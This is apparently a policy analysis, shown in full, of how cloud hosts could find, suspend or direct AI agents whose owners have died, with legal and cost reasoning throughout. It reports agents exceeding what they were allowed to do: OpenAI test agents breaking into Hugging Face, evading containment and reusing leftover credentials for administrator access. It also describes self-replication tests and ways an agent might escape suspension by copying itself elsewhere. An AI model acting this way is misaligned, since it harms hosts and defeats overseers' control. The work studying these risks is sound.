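| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model's family, finding one last version on 29 July |

Hugging Face locked the agents out without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, says that the company still didn't know which model had powered them. Mogull (2026) points out in *Downwind of the Labs* that Hugging Face also had no contract with OpenAI covering the tests. It didn't need a contract to revoke logins and rebuild its own machines. A host that finds an abandoned agent doing damage on its systems can likewise stop it first and look for the principal afterwards.

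Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but it couldn't turn them off, because they were running at OpenAI. According to Wijk and colleagues, one of the remaining agents noticed that a login had stopped working and told the others. Another took an error to mean that a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. The letting firm's server host would be in a stronger position, because it could stop the program itself.

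The lockout's success is hard to judge because the agents' activity had already fallen a lot. The agents that stopped on 12 July included most of the important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, since so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget. Nobody knows whether the lockout would have worked against all 700 agents.

OpenAI's earlier attempt to contain its agents failed quickly. It closed the route they had used in June and early July, but the new agents it then launched built another message board within about a day. Some of the research model's agents had been trained while an earlier board existed. Closing one channel did little good while OpenAI kept starting agents with the same habits and similar tasks.

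An agent can also use credentials that another agent left behind. OpenAI's technical report describes how, on 19 July, agents running a different model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Similarly, if the letting firm's agent had stored its bank password in a shared folder, another agent could use the password after the server had stopped.

These accounts have limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The only account of the late July shutdowns is OpenAI's own.

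OpenAI had staff who could end the tests, delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and search for remaining versions of the model. It still took OpenAI nine days after making the connection to shut down the last one. If an abandoned agent's principal is dead, that work falls to the hosts, and each host can search only its own systems.

Victims also can't be relied on to report intrusions. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three hadn't noticed.

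### Finding somewhere else to run

An agent can survive a suspension only if it already has somewhere else to run, because it can't act once it has stopped. The letting firm's agent would need to copy only its program, memory and credentials to a new server, because its model runs elsewhere. An agent that runs its own model also has to copy the model, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and find a machine with suitable chips.

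In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the separate skills a model would need to replicate itself. Its test suite, *RepliBench*, had 86 tasks covering how to obtain resources, copy out a model's files, install a copy on new computers and keep it running there. The five leading models of the time did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, though they passed many of the tasks and were improving quickly. Some of the tests used simulated payment companies and cloud providers, and the institute cautioned that passing every task wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself from start to finish.

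Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a later test of the whole process, in which agents broke into another machine and started a working copy of an AI model there.

| Model doing the work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

Anyone can download the two Qwen models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also installed copies of Qwen, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those models' files. A successful copy could then attack another machine and repeat the process. Each target machine had one of four kinds of security weakness, so 81% isn't the rate to expect against a well-defended company. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, and lack of skill is no longer a good reason to assume an agent will stay where it is.

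The letting firm's agent has little reason to move to another server unless its host warns it of a shutdown. If the owners had told it to keep the repairs line open at all times, and it read an email from the host saying that the server would stop in 14 days, renting a server elsewhere would be a sensible way to follow its instructions. The agent wouldn't need any wish to survive to do this, and the warning would have given it two weeks to prepare.

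A fair procedure should warn customers before suspending their agents, but an agent that reads the warning could move to another host first. A host could reduce this risk by sending warnings by post or phone, or to a contact address that the agent can't read. A managed platform could also block new spending when it sends the first warning. A server host can't stop the agent from opening an account at another company, although a strict identity check there might.

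### When copies outrun suspensions

Once an agent can make copies, the result depends on how fast hosts find them. Suppose each copy makes *c* new copies a day on average, and hosts suspend a fraction *s* of the existing copies each day. If *s* is at least as large as *c*, the agent eventually dies out. If *s* is smaller, it may still die out by luck while there are only a few copies. Starting from *n* copies, and assuming that the rates stay constant and the copies act independently:

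**chance that every copy is eventually stopped = (*s* ÷ *c*)*ⁿ***

If each copy makes another every 10 days, *c* is 0.1. If hosts take an average of 5 days to find and suspend a copy, *s* is 0.2 and the agent will die out. If they take 20 days, *s* is 0.05, and the chance of stopping every copy is 50% if there is one at the start but about 3% if there are five. It matters more that hosts act early than that they act forcefully, and a renewal system that lets an orphaned agent run for an average of two months would be much too slow.

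After finding one copy, real hosts could search for others with the same files or payment details, which would raise *s*. The agent could lower *s* by changing its files or spreading to countries where hosts ignore complaints.

Money limits the spread of copies that pay for their hosting. Ten copies of the letting firm's agent would use up its money in 5 days instead of 50, because copying the program wouldn't bring in more rent. A copy on a hacked machine pays nothing, but the machine's owner has a strong reason to remove it, whether or not anyone supervises the copy.

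### Agents built so that no host can stop them

Some developers have benign reasons for wanting their agents to be hard to stop or control. In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots gave an agent control of a social media account and changed the passwords so that they couldn't log in themselves. They wanted to prove that no human was secretly writing its posts. Other developers want users to be able to trust an agent with money without having to trust the company that made it. Some want a service that a government can't censor, or one that will continue if its maker goes out of business.

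The Nous Research agent ran using confidential computing, which prevents a host from reading the agent's data or changing what it does. The host can still switch off the machine, so an agent built this way can be easy to suspend even if the host can't direct it.

An agent can avoid depending on one host by running on several. Marketplaces such as Akash let it rent machines from many independent providers and pay them in cryptocurrency. Suppose it uses three providers, and each is 90% likely to suspend it within a month of receiving a report. If they decide independently, the chance that all three suspend it is 73%. With ten providers, the chance that all of them suspend it falls to 35%, and the agent may have replaced some of the lost machines by then.

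The parts that run on a blockchain are even harder to stop. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hid where money came from. GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed Tornado Cash's code, and the Tornado Cash website went offline. The programs kept working because in 2020 their developers had given up the ability to change them, and nobody else had it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't treat these unchangeable programs as property, partly because nobody could own them.

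Tornado Cash, though, was a simple set of rules rather than an AI agent. A blockchain can store an agent's money and enforce fixed rules for spending it, but running a large model there would be far too slow and expensive. The model has to run on ordinary machines, each of which has an owner. If every owner suspended the agent, it would stop running, although its wallet could survive.

Independence also costs more. The provider of a commercial model can refuse to serve the agent, so to avoid that risk the agent has to rent a machine that can run an open model. At an assumed 2 dollars an hour, one machine costs 48 dollars a day, and three, for redundancy, cost 144. The letting firm's three flats bring in 12 dollars a day in commission, so its agent would need 36 flats to pay for three machines. An agent that trades successfully could afford them, but most abandoned agents probably do ordinary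 office work and couldn't.

### Checking for other copies

A host can't tell from one server whether it has found the whole agent, but it can check before acting. It can look through the customer's account for other machines, including those in other countries, and see which outside addresses the server contacts regularly. If one of those addresses is another rented machine, it may be only a backup, but it is worth asking that machine's host about it. Hugging Face contacted Modal in a similar way, without a court order. The second host may refuse to help, particularly if its own customer is paying and has done nothing wrong.

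Saving the records before closing anything permanently also helps. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline of about 17,600 actions, which the company reconstructed with the help of logs it recovered from the borrowed machine while fighting off the agents. Wiping that machine first might have destroyed much of the evidence of where else the agents had been.

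No published figures show how many abandoned agents have a second copy. A check on the letting firm's agent would most likely find one server, one account with a model provider and one login at the bank. In that case, suspending the server account would be enough to stop the agent. If the check found a second server, opened a week after both owners had died, the host would have good reason to warn the company hosting it before acting, so that both could suspend their servers at the same time.

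## What a wrong or abrupt suspension costs, and who answers for it

Suspending the letting firm's agent would also stop the work it does for the firm's tenants. If the server host suspended the account on a January evening, a tenant whose boiler had failed that afternoon would keep writing to a mailbox that nobody read. That would happen even if the host was right that both owners were dead. If the owners were alive and on a long flight, the host would also have shut down a working business.

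Leaving the agent alone also does harm, but usually slowly, as the heirs' money drains away and the owners' instructions go out of date. A suspension does most of its damage in the first few days, and the amount depends largely on how the host carries it out.

### The train at Lac-Mégantic

Perez uses a railway disaster to show that a halt can itself be dangerous. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train had 72 tank cars of crude oil, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure.

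That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, in line with the railway's instructions. With no locomotive running, the air pressure leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the center of town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters had good reason to shut the engine down, but it was helping to hold the train in place. Canada and the United States then issued emergency rules on how to secure a stopped train. Canada's transport ministry, for example, barred railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

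A letting firm's agent could hardly cause anything comparable, but its host, like the firefighters, may not know what depends on the system it is switching off. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage blocked chlorine warnings at a German theme park hotel, and 15 guests were injured (Okunytė, 2026, *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*). Suspending the wrong account could also silence an alarm.

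The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or equivalent, that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. A reasonable definition is a state in which the system does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. By that definition, cutting off only the letting firm's model could be worse than stopping the whole agent, because the program might keep sending automatic acknowledgements to tenants with broken boilers, who would then wait for a plumber nobody had called.

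Other lawmakers have dealt with parts of the problem. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require providers to store the records when they stop a service because of a major security threat, and to tell users before a service ends. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which wouldn't include three flats.

### An orderly suspension

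Suppose the host stops the letting firm's agent on a Tuesday. The table gives some invented examples of what the agent might leave unfinished.

| Unfinished business | After an abrupt stop | After an orderly suspension |
|---|---|---|
| A plumber booked for Thursday | Arrives, fits the part and doesn't get paid | Gets paid, and the agent books no more work |
| A 1,500-dollar deposit owed to a tenant who has moved out | The tenant waits and doesn't know whom to ask | The agent returns any undisputed part and records the rest for the executor |
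| Rent received but not yet recorded | The heirs may chase a tenant who has paid | The records are complete before the host copies them |
| Five supplier payments, three already sent | A restarted agent may pay the three again | All five go through, or the log shows which did |

A managed platform could achieve most of the right-hand column by working in a set order. It would first block new commitments, because otherwise the unfinished business would keep growing. The US Federal Aviation Administration did something similar when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Its order took effect immediately but let planes already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing".

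The platform would then let existing commitments finish or lapse. The plumber booked for Thursday should come, but the agent could cancel a repainting job planned for next month. This stage needs a deadline, perhaps 14 days, because a busy agent always has something pending. It would also help if the platform held each payment for a day, so that somebody could still cancel one that the agent had started just before the block. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect for some risky actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles.

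The platform would save the agent's files, memory and logs once the agent was idle, so that the copy didn't capture a half-finished payment run. Ideally, it would also save an earlier copy in case the winding down went wrong, and keep both where the agent couldn't alter them.

The people who rely on the agent also need to know that it has stopped. Perez describes a 2013 incident at Holland Park station on the London Underground, where a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A tenant who smells gas and gets no answer from the firm's mailbox is in a similar position. The platform could set up an automatic reply saying that the service had stopped and giving an emergency number, without reading the tenants' messages or mentioning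 the owners' deaths.

Some agents need a faster stop. Machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, which cuts the power at the end, and an agent that is breaking into hospital computers calls for the immediate kind. But the letting firm's actual host could do little to make a stop controlled. It rents out a bare server, so it could copy the disk and stop the machine, but not much else. The host might ask the agent to wind up its own affairs, but that would mean giving the agent instructions.

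### Three shutdowns at Google Cloud

The best-documented cases of hosts cutting off customers all involve Google. In 2016 Google warned CareSet, a healthcare research startup in Houston, that one of its systems appeared to be attacking other computers. *Here's Why Google Shut Down One of Its Cloud Customers* (Darrow, 2016) reports that CareSet's staff struggled to understand the email and couldn't open its link to a remedy. After three days Google shut off the account, including access to stored data. CareSet's chief executive blamed Google in a blog post but later admitted that the company's own configuration error had let outsiders misuse its sites. Google had found a real problem but explained it badly.

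Google Cloud deleted a private cloud used by UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that had done nothing wrong. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff left one field blank when they set up the private cloud in early 2023. The system gave it a one-year term, which nobody knew about, and deleted it when the year was up. Google sent no warning because it warned customers only before deletions they had requested. It did not delete UniSuper's whole account, and the fund's backups survived, but its online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

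A renewal rule also sets an expiry date with automatic consequences, so UniSuper's case is a warning about how to design one. If Google had only suspended the private cloud when the expiry date passed, and kept its data, it could probably have restored the cloud much faster.

The most recent case came closer to the mass suspension of suspicious accounts that a host looking for unsupervised agents might attempt. On 19 May 2026 Google's automated systems suspended Railway, a company that runs other businesses' software. Railway's own account, *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), says Google did this incorrectly, as part of an action against many accounts, and without contacting customers first. But TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026), without naming its source, says Google had seen a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and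 had warned the affected users. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) says Google made no public statement about the cause.

Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, within about 20 minutes of the first failures, but the outage lasted around eight hours. The disks, machines and network each had to be recovered separately. Programs that Railway ran on AWS and on its own machines also became unreachable, because the system that directed traffic to them was at Google. Railway's users couldn't access their own backups either.

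| Case | Cause | Time to restore | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CareSet, 2016 | The customer's configuration error, followed by an unclear warning | About a day | Access restored after a public complaint; clearer instructions promised |
| UniSuper, 2024 | A field that Google staff left blank | Nine days | Joint recovery effort and apology; Google retired the tool and checked other private clouds |
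| Railway, 2026 | An automated suspension, disputed in its details | About eight hours | Access restored; Railway planned to keep Google only as a backup |

None of these accounts mentions compensation. The customers in them were also unusually well placed to get help. Darrow says Google became more helpful after CareSet's blog post spread on Twitter, and Railway had its own Google account manager and reportedly spent eight figures a year with Google. The owner of a letting firm who comes back from holiday to find the server off would have neither advantage.

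Railway's customers had even less information. In *Railway Needs a Real RCA, Not a Policy Reminder*, a post on Railway's forum, one of them asked whether the cause was billing, abuse, account verification or something else. A platform like Railway could host thousands of properly supervised agents. If Google suspended the platform's account because one agent had lost its principal, all the others could stop too, and their principals might never learn why.

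*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000. Those operators are far larger than the letting firm. A day without its agent might cost the firm a few hundred dollars, mostly in plumbers' call-out fees, and it would also have to apologize to tenants.

### How sure a host should be before it suspends

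The cost of a mistake matters more when the host is unsure that the customer has gone. Let *U* be the harm that suspension prevents if nobody supervises the agent, *C* the harm that any stop does to people like the tenants, and *W* the extra harm to a living customer if the host is wrong. Suspension does more good than harm when the chance that nobody is supervising the agent is greater than:

**(*C* + *W*) ÷ (*U* + *W*)**

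Suppose, using invented amounts, that the letting firm's agent would waste $1,500 if left alone. An abrupt stop would cost the tenants $1,200, and an orderly one would cost them $200. A wrongful suspension would cost living owners another $2,000 if the host took a week to reverse it, or $500 if it took a day.

| | Abrupt stop | Orderly suspension |
|---|---|---|
| A week to reverse a mistake | 91% | 63% |
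| A day to reverse a mistake | 85% | 35% |

In the earlier example of a host that tested its accounts and then tried twice to reach the flagged customers, 83% of those who stayed silent were gone. That is enough to justify an orderly suspension but not an abrupt one. If the agent threatened 50,000 dollars of damage instead of 1,500, a chance of about 6% that the customer was gone would justify even an abrupt stop that took a week to reverse.

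The formula can also give a result above 100%, which happens when stopping the agent would hurt the tenants more than the agent would hurt anyone. The host should then leave the agent running even if it is certain the owners are dead, at least until someone else can take over the repairs.

### Whether hosts would use the power fairly

Hosts have little reason to suspend an abandoned agent that pays its bills. A host is more likely to neglect these accounts because checking them takes staff time and nobody complains than because it wants the revenue. A thousand agents like the letting firm's would bring in 1.46 million dollars a year, a small sum for a large cloud company.

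Hosts also have reasons to treat some agents more harshly than others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell products that compete with their customers', and all three now make their own AI models. If the letting firm's server host also sold a model, it would want the 8 dollars a day that the agent spends on another company's model. It could give agents that used its own model a longer grace period and say that it could see more of what they were doing. Favoritism would be hard to prove because that explanation might be true.

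Competition restrains hosts somewhat. AWS sells access to rivals' models because customers want them, and a host with a reputation for sudden suspensions will lose business. InfoQ quotes a Railway customer who made an emergency move to Azure because of the outage. But moving is difficult for most customers. In July 2025 an inquiry by Britain's competition authority found that AWS and Microsoft each received 30 to 40% of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year.

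Disputes over human customers show what people hope and fear hosts will do with their discretion. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. AWS said it had reported dozens of posts encouraging violence and that Parler couldn't or wouldn't remove such posts effectively. It gave about a day's notice and promised to preserve Parler's data. Parler sued, alleging among other things that AWS was helping Twitter, a larger rival. A federal judge found very little evidence for that claim and refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler found another host and was back online after about five weeks.

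People who favor host discretion can say that AWS acted against a plausible danger faster than a court would have, and that Parler got a hearing within days. Their opponents can say that one company's decision took a network with millions of users offline for weeks. Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores that same weekend.

The second dispute began in August 2025, when the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered an outside review. In September it said it had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company relied on its own business records and said it had not read the customer's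 content.

Microsoft's intervention was narrower than Parler's suspension, and it suggests that a host can act on an outside report without opening anyone's files. But Microsoft acted only after press reports and protests by its employees, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article. Other governments could also reasonably worry about relying on a foreign company that may switch off part of a defense ministry's computing.

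Both customers could hire lawyers, talk to journalists and move their data. An agent's dead owner can't do any of this, but a living owner whose agent was wrongly suspended can at least complain, and that complaint would be far easier to settle than Parler's. AWS and Parler could argue indefinitely about whether Parler policed its users well enough. A host that suspends an agent because nobody supervises it has no reason to continue once an identified person says they supervise it. If the host has to accept that answer, the power to suspend unsupervised agents is harder to abuse than a general power to drop harmful customers.

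### Notice, reasons and appeal

CareSet had three days' notice and still lost its service, so a notice has to be clear as well as early. The host should tell the customer what will happen, when, and exactly how to prevent it. For an unsupervised agent, the notice could be a single sentence asking a named person to confirm in a way the agent can't imitate. Notice can't protect the tenants, however, because they aren't the host's customers and the host doesn't know who they are.

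The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a host that suspends a customer over illegal or forbidden information to explain the decision. Only online platforms, which spread users' information to the public, must also offer an internal appeal. A cloud host that suspended the letting firm's agent would probably fall outside both rules, because it would be acting on the owners' absence and not on anything forbidden they had stored.

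An appeal over an abandoned agent could be simple. If an identified owner asked for the agent back, the host would restore it within a working day. An heir would also have to show authority over the estate and agree to supervise the agent. Railway's eight hours of repairs suggest that the host should have to restore the machines and connections as well as reopen the account.

A successful appeal may achieve little if the host can suspend the account again for another reason. Perez describes how oil companies faced a similar problem after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. A court blocked the US government's six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this wasn't contempt of court.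 The 30-day clauses in hosting contracts give cloud hosts similar freedom, so a right to appeal would need a rule that stops hosts from using those clauses to get around an appeal they lost.

### Immunity and compensation

Perez thinks a law on stopping AI has to settle who should pay when a suspension turns out to be wrong, which existing AI laws leave open. Ordinary contract law gives the customer little. Hosting contracts usually cap what the host owes, often at about a year's fees. For the letting firm, that cap would be 1,460 dollars, and a refund for one lost day would be 4 dollars. The tenants have no contract with the host, and courts in Britain and the United States generally don't make a company compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

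Hosts would still want protection from lawsuits, especially if the law also required them to suspend unsupervised agents. Without it, they could be fined for waiting to suspend an agent or sued for suspending it. Complete immunity would solve that problem but leave hosts with much less reason to be careful.

Under US copyright law, a company that removes a user's material in good faith after a complaint is generally protected from the user's claims, as long as it tells the user promptly. If the user formally objects, the company must put the material back within 10 to 14 business days unless the person who complained goes to court. A similar rule could protect a host that had sent clear notices, suspended the agent in an orderly way, kept its data and restored the agent promptly when asked. Even two weeks would be far too long to wait for boiler repairs, so the deadline for restoring an agent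 would have to be shorter.

Such a rule would distinguish between the Google cases fairly well. Google would have had a good claim to immunity in the CareSet case, though the unclear email might have weakened it. It would have had no claim in the UniSuper case, because it sent no notice and deleted the data. A court would have to decide whether Google had warned Railway before ruling on immunity in that case.

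Immunity leaves the loss with whoever suffered it, so lawmakers could pair it with a modest payment that the host owes regardless of fault. In the earlier renewal example, a host with 100,000 agents wrongly suspended about 410 a year when it asked for renewal every 180 days. At an average of 500 dollars each, the payments would total about 205,000 dollars a year, or about 2 dollars per agent. Renewal every 30 days would lead to about 2,430 wrongful suspensions a year and raise the cost to about 12 dollars per agent. The host could add this to its prices, and the expense would give it a reason to improve its reminders.

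Customers who ignored several reminders have a weak claim to such a payment. Tenants and plumbers have a stronger one because they received no reminders. A fund could pay them first, up to a fixed limit and on simple evidence such as a plumber's unpaid invoice. They could also claim when the host was right that the owners were gone, since they lose just as much from the suspension.

### Publishing the mistakes

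Railways count their unnecessary stops. Perez cites Greater Anglia, an English train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Hosts could publish similar annual figures on the agents they suspended for lack of supervision, including how long each one took to restore.

If they also broke the figures down by which company made each agent's model, outsiders could look for favoritism. Suppose a host suspended 2% of the agents that used its own model and 6% of those that used a rival's. The gap could reflect favoritism, or customers of the managed platform might be better at answering reminders. A regulator could ask the host to compare customers with similar accounts and response rates, and to explain any gap that remained.

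## Whether a host should ever direct an agent instead of stopping it

An orderly suspension would require the letting firm's agent to finish a few jobs before it stopped, such as paying Thursday's plumber. The firm's owners are dead, so any order to do this would have to come from a host.

A host that freezes an abandoned agent keeps somebody else's property safe until a person with a right to it turns up. If it gives the agent instructions, it is running somebody else's business, even if only for two weeks. People who are happy for a host to freeze an agent may reasonably object to the host directing it.

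### From a freeze to a takeover

A host could intervene in at least six ways, which give it more and more control over the agent's work.

| Intervention | What the host must be able to reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the agent | The server, or the model's answers | Few; contracts usually allow it |
| Block outgoing actions | The gateway between the agent and its tools | On a bare server, the host can block the bank's internet addresses but can't tell a payment from a balance check |
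| Pass on a notice that the customer is gone | Anything the agent reads, such as its mailbox | The agent may ignore the notice or react unpredictably |
| Order a wind-down | The agent's instructions | The customer never agreed to take orders from the host |
| Hand the agent to a new principal | The account and its credentials | The host must find out who has a right to them |
| Use the agent for the host's own ends | Instructions and credentials | Contract, property and criminal law |

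A host can freeze or block an agent through the machine or the network, without the agent's cooperation. Tools for this are improving. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform that the chip maker Nvidia launched in September 2026, which keeps each agent in a sandbox and can quarantine one that tries to leave, using separate hardware. This makes an agent easier to contain but doesn't make it follow a host's orders.

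A host can't predict how an agent will respond to a notice that its owners have died. The agent might tell every tenant, start searching for heirs or carry on as before. So a notice isn't necessarily milder than a block, even though it only states a fact.

A host needs access to an agent's instructions to order a wind-down. The letting firm's server host doesn't have that access, and confidential computing would prevent it elsewhere. The model provider could add an order to the agent's requests, but it can't see whether the agent's program carries out the model's response. A managed platform can give the agent new instructions, but if it runs another company's model, that company decided how the model responds to them.

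### What the law lets a host touch

Owning the machine doesn't give a host the right to use everything the agent can reach. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or sending commands that intentionally damage one without authorization. Damage includes impairing a program or its data. A host may access its own hardware, and its contract lets it suspend a customer's program. Rewriting the program's instructions is harder to defend because large hosts' contracts don't mention it.

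The bank's computers are a clearer problem, because a host that logged in with the letting firm's password would have neither the bank's permission nor the firm's. Telling the agent to log in probably wouldn't change that. Prosecutors may also take more interest in such cases now, since Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order requires the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally.

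A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish serious cases of breaking into information systems or altering data "without right". It does not cover acts that the owner or another right holder permits. The host has rights in the server and the customer has rights in the data, so whether the host could lawfully direct the agent would depend a good deal on the contract.

Laws on the secrecy of messages treat reading messages differently from passing them on. The US Stored Communications Act generally doesn't stop a provider from looking at messages stored on its own service, but it restricts giving their contents to anybody else without consent. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a dead man's personal representatives could give that consent for him. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2018, when it let parents into their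 dead daughter's Facebook account. These rulings help a host hand an account to the right person, but they don't let the host act as that person.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects messages on public communications services from surveillance by anyone except their users, unless the users consent or the law allows it. The letting firm's tenants are also users, and they haven't consented to a cloud company reading about their debts.

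Directing an agent would also make a host more responsible for what the agent does. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a host normally handles tenants' data only on its customer's documented instructions. If it starts deciding what the data is for, it takes on the customer's legal duties. The host would also risk losing its liability exemption under the Digital Services Act, which doesn't apply when the customer acts under the host's authority or control. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A host that had told the letting firm's agent what to write to tenants would also have trouble arguing that the agent was responsible for those messages.

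English common law distinguishes between looking after a dead person's property and managing it. Someone who meddles in an estate without authority can become liable as if they were its executor. Locking up goods to keep them safe doesn't count as meddling, but using the dead person's money to pay their debts generally does. If the letting firm's owners had held the accounts personally, a host could safely freeze the firm's agent by that standard, but would risk liability by telling it to pay the plumber.

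### What a wind-down could protect

The best argument for limited direction is that the firm's obligations continue while its agent is frozen. On the earlier figures, a wind-down would save the tenants 1,000 dollars compared with an abrupt stop. An abrupt stop could also cost the heirs money, because in some American states a landlord who keeps a deposit too long can owe the tenant two or three times the amount. If the agent stopped before returning a 1,500-dollar deposit, a payment it could make in seconds, the estate could face a claim for 4,500 dollars.

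Creditors also benefit from complete records. If the agent spends its last few days matching payments to invoices, an executor will know whom to pay. The agent can probably do this better than anyone else, since it made the bookings.

Some legal systems have rules for people who look after an absent person's affairs without being asked, such as a neighbor who has a burst pipe repaired. Under Germany's Civil Code, the neighbor must act in the owner's interest and follow the owner's known or likely wishes. The neighbor must also tell the owner as soon as possible and wait for a decision unless delay would be dangerous. The neighbor can usually recover expenses. Someone averting an urgent danger is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence. Common-law countries are much more reluctant to recognize such arrangements.

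Telling the agent to send tenants an emergency number would fit the German rule fairly well, because a gas leak has to be dealt with before a probate court can act. Having the agent settle accounts for two weeks would fit it less well, since most of that work could wait for an administrator.

### Why hosts make poor managers

A trustee must put the beneficiaries' interests ahead of their own, and a court can remove one who doesn't. A host must do what its contract with the customer promises, but it generally has no wider duty of loyalty. It may also compete with companies whose products the agent uses, and the customer often owes it money.

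A host that directs an agent to wind down a firm can use the agent for its own benefit by adding one instruction about unpaid hosting charges. Suppose the firm's account holds 600 dollars when the server host steps in, and the firm owes 120 dollars to the host, 240 to the model provider and 400 to a plumber. If the three shared the money in proportion to their debts, each would recover about 79% of what it was owed, and the host would receive about 95 dollars. If the host instead told the agent to pay the hosting bill first, it would collect all 120. Insolvency law often lets a liquidator recover payments that unfairly favored one creditor, but in this case nobody has appointed a liquidator.

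A more scrupulous host still wouldn't know what its customers wanted. The owners might have wanted the firm to close, or they might have promised it to a niece who had agreed to take it over. They might have told a tenant over coffee that a late rent payment was fine. A host that ordered the agent to collect all debts before closing would unknowingly break that promise to the tenant.

The host's ignorance matters less when it only hands the agent to someone who has a right to it. An executor or a new director can then decide whether to wind the business down, and answers to the heirs or the company for that decision. The host should require court papers or a company register entry as proof of that right, even though this takes longer, because the transfer could give a stranger access to the bank account.

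### Whose instructions the agent would follow

The host can freeze an agent that ignores its orders, but a wind-down works only if the agent follows them. AI companies train their models to be selective about whose orders they follow.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's rules for its models, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its other messages, then instructions from the application's developer, and then the user's. Emails, web pages and other material that arrives through tools have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

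OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the texts and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. In the company's own summary, given in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work. A company that only rents out the server has no role in this arrangement.

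The letting firm's owners were both developer and user. Under the 2025 rules, a later instruction of the same or higher rank can replace theirs, but an instruction doesn't expire when the person who gave it dies. An email from the server host would count only as information, so if the agent followed the rules strictly, it would keep following its dead owners' instructions even if the host told it to do something else.

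However, a model has to rely on labels to identify who sent a message. The surrounding program labels each message as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. If a managed platform inserted its own order as a developer message, the order would carry the developer's authority and override the owners' instructions because it came later. The platform would have no more standing under OpenAI's rules than before, but the model probably wouldn't detect the substitution. OpenAI doesn't need to pose as the developer when it provides the model itself, because its own messages, which the developer may not know about, outrank the developer's.

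Anthropic's constitution, the rules for its model Claude, has a similar ranking. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Anthropic at the top, then the "operators" that build on Claude, then users, with Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" as the final authority. A server host isn't on this list either.

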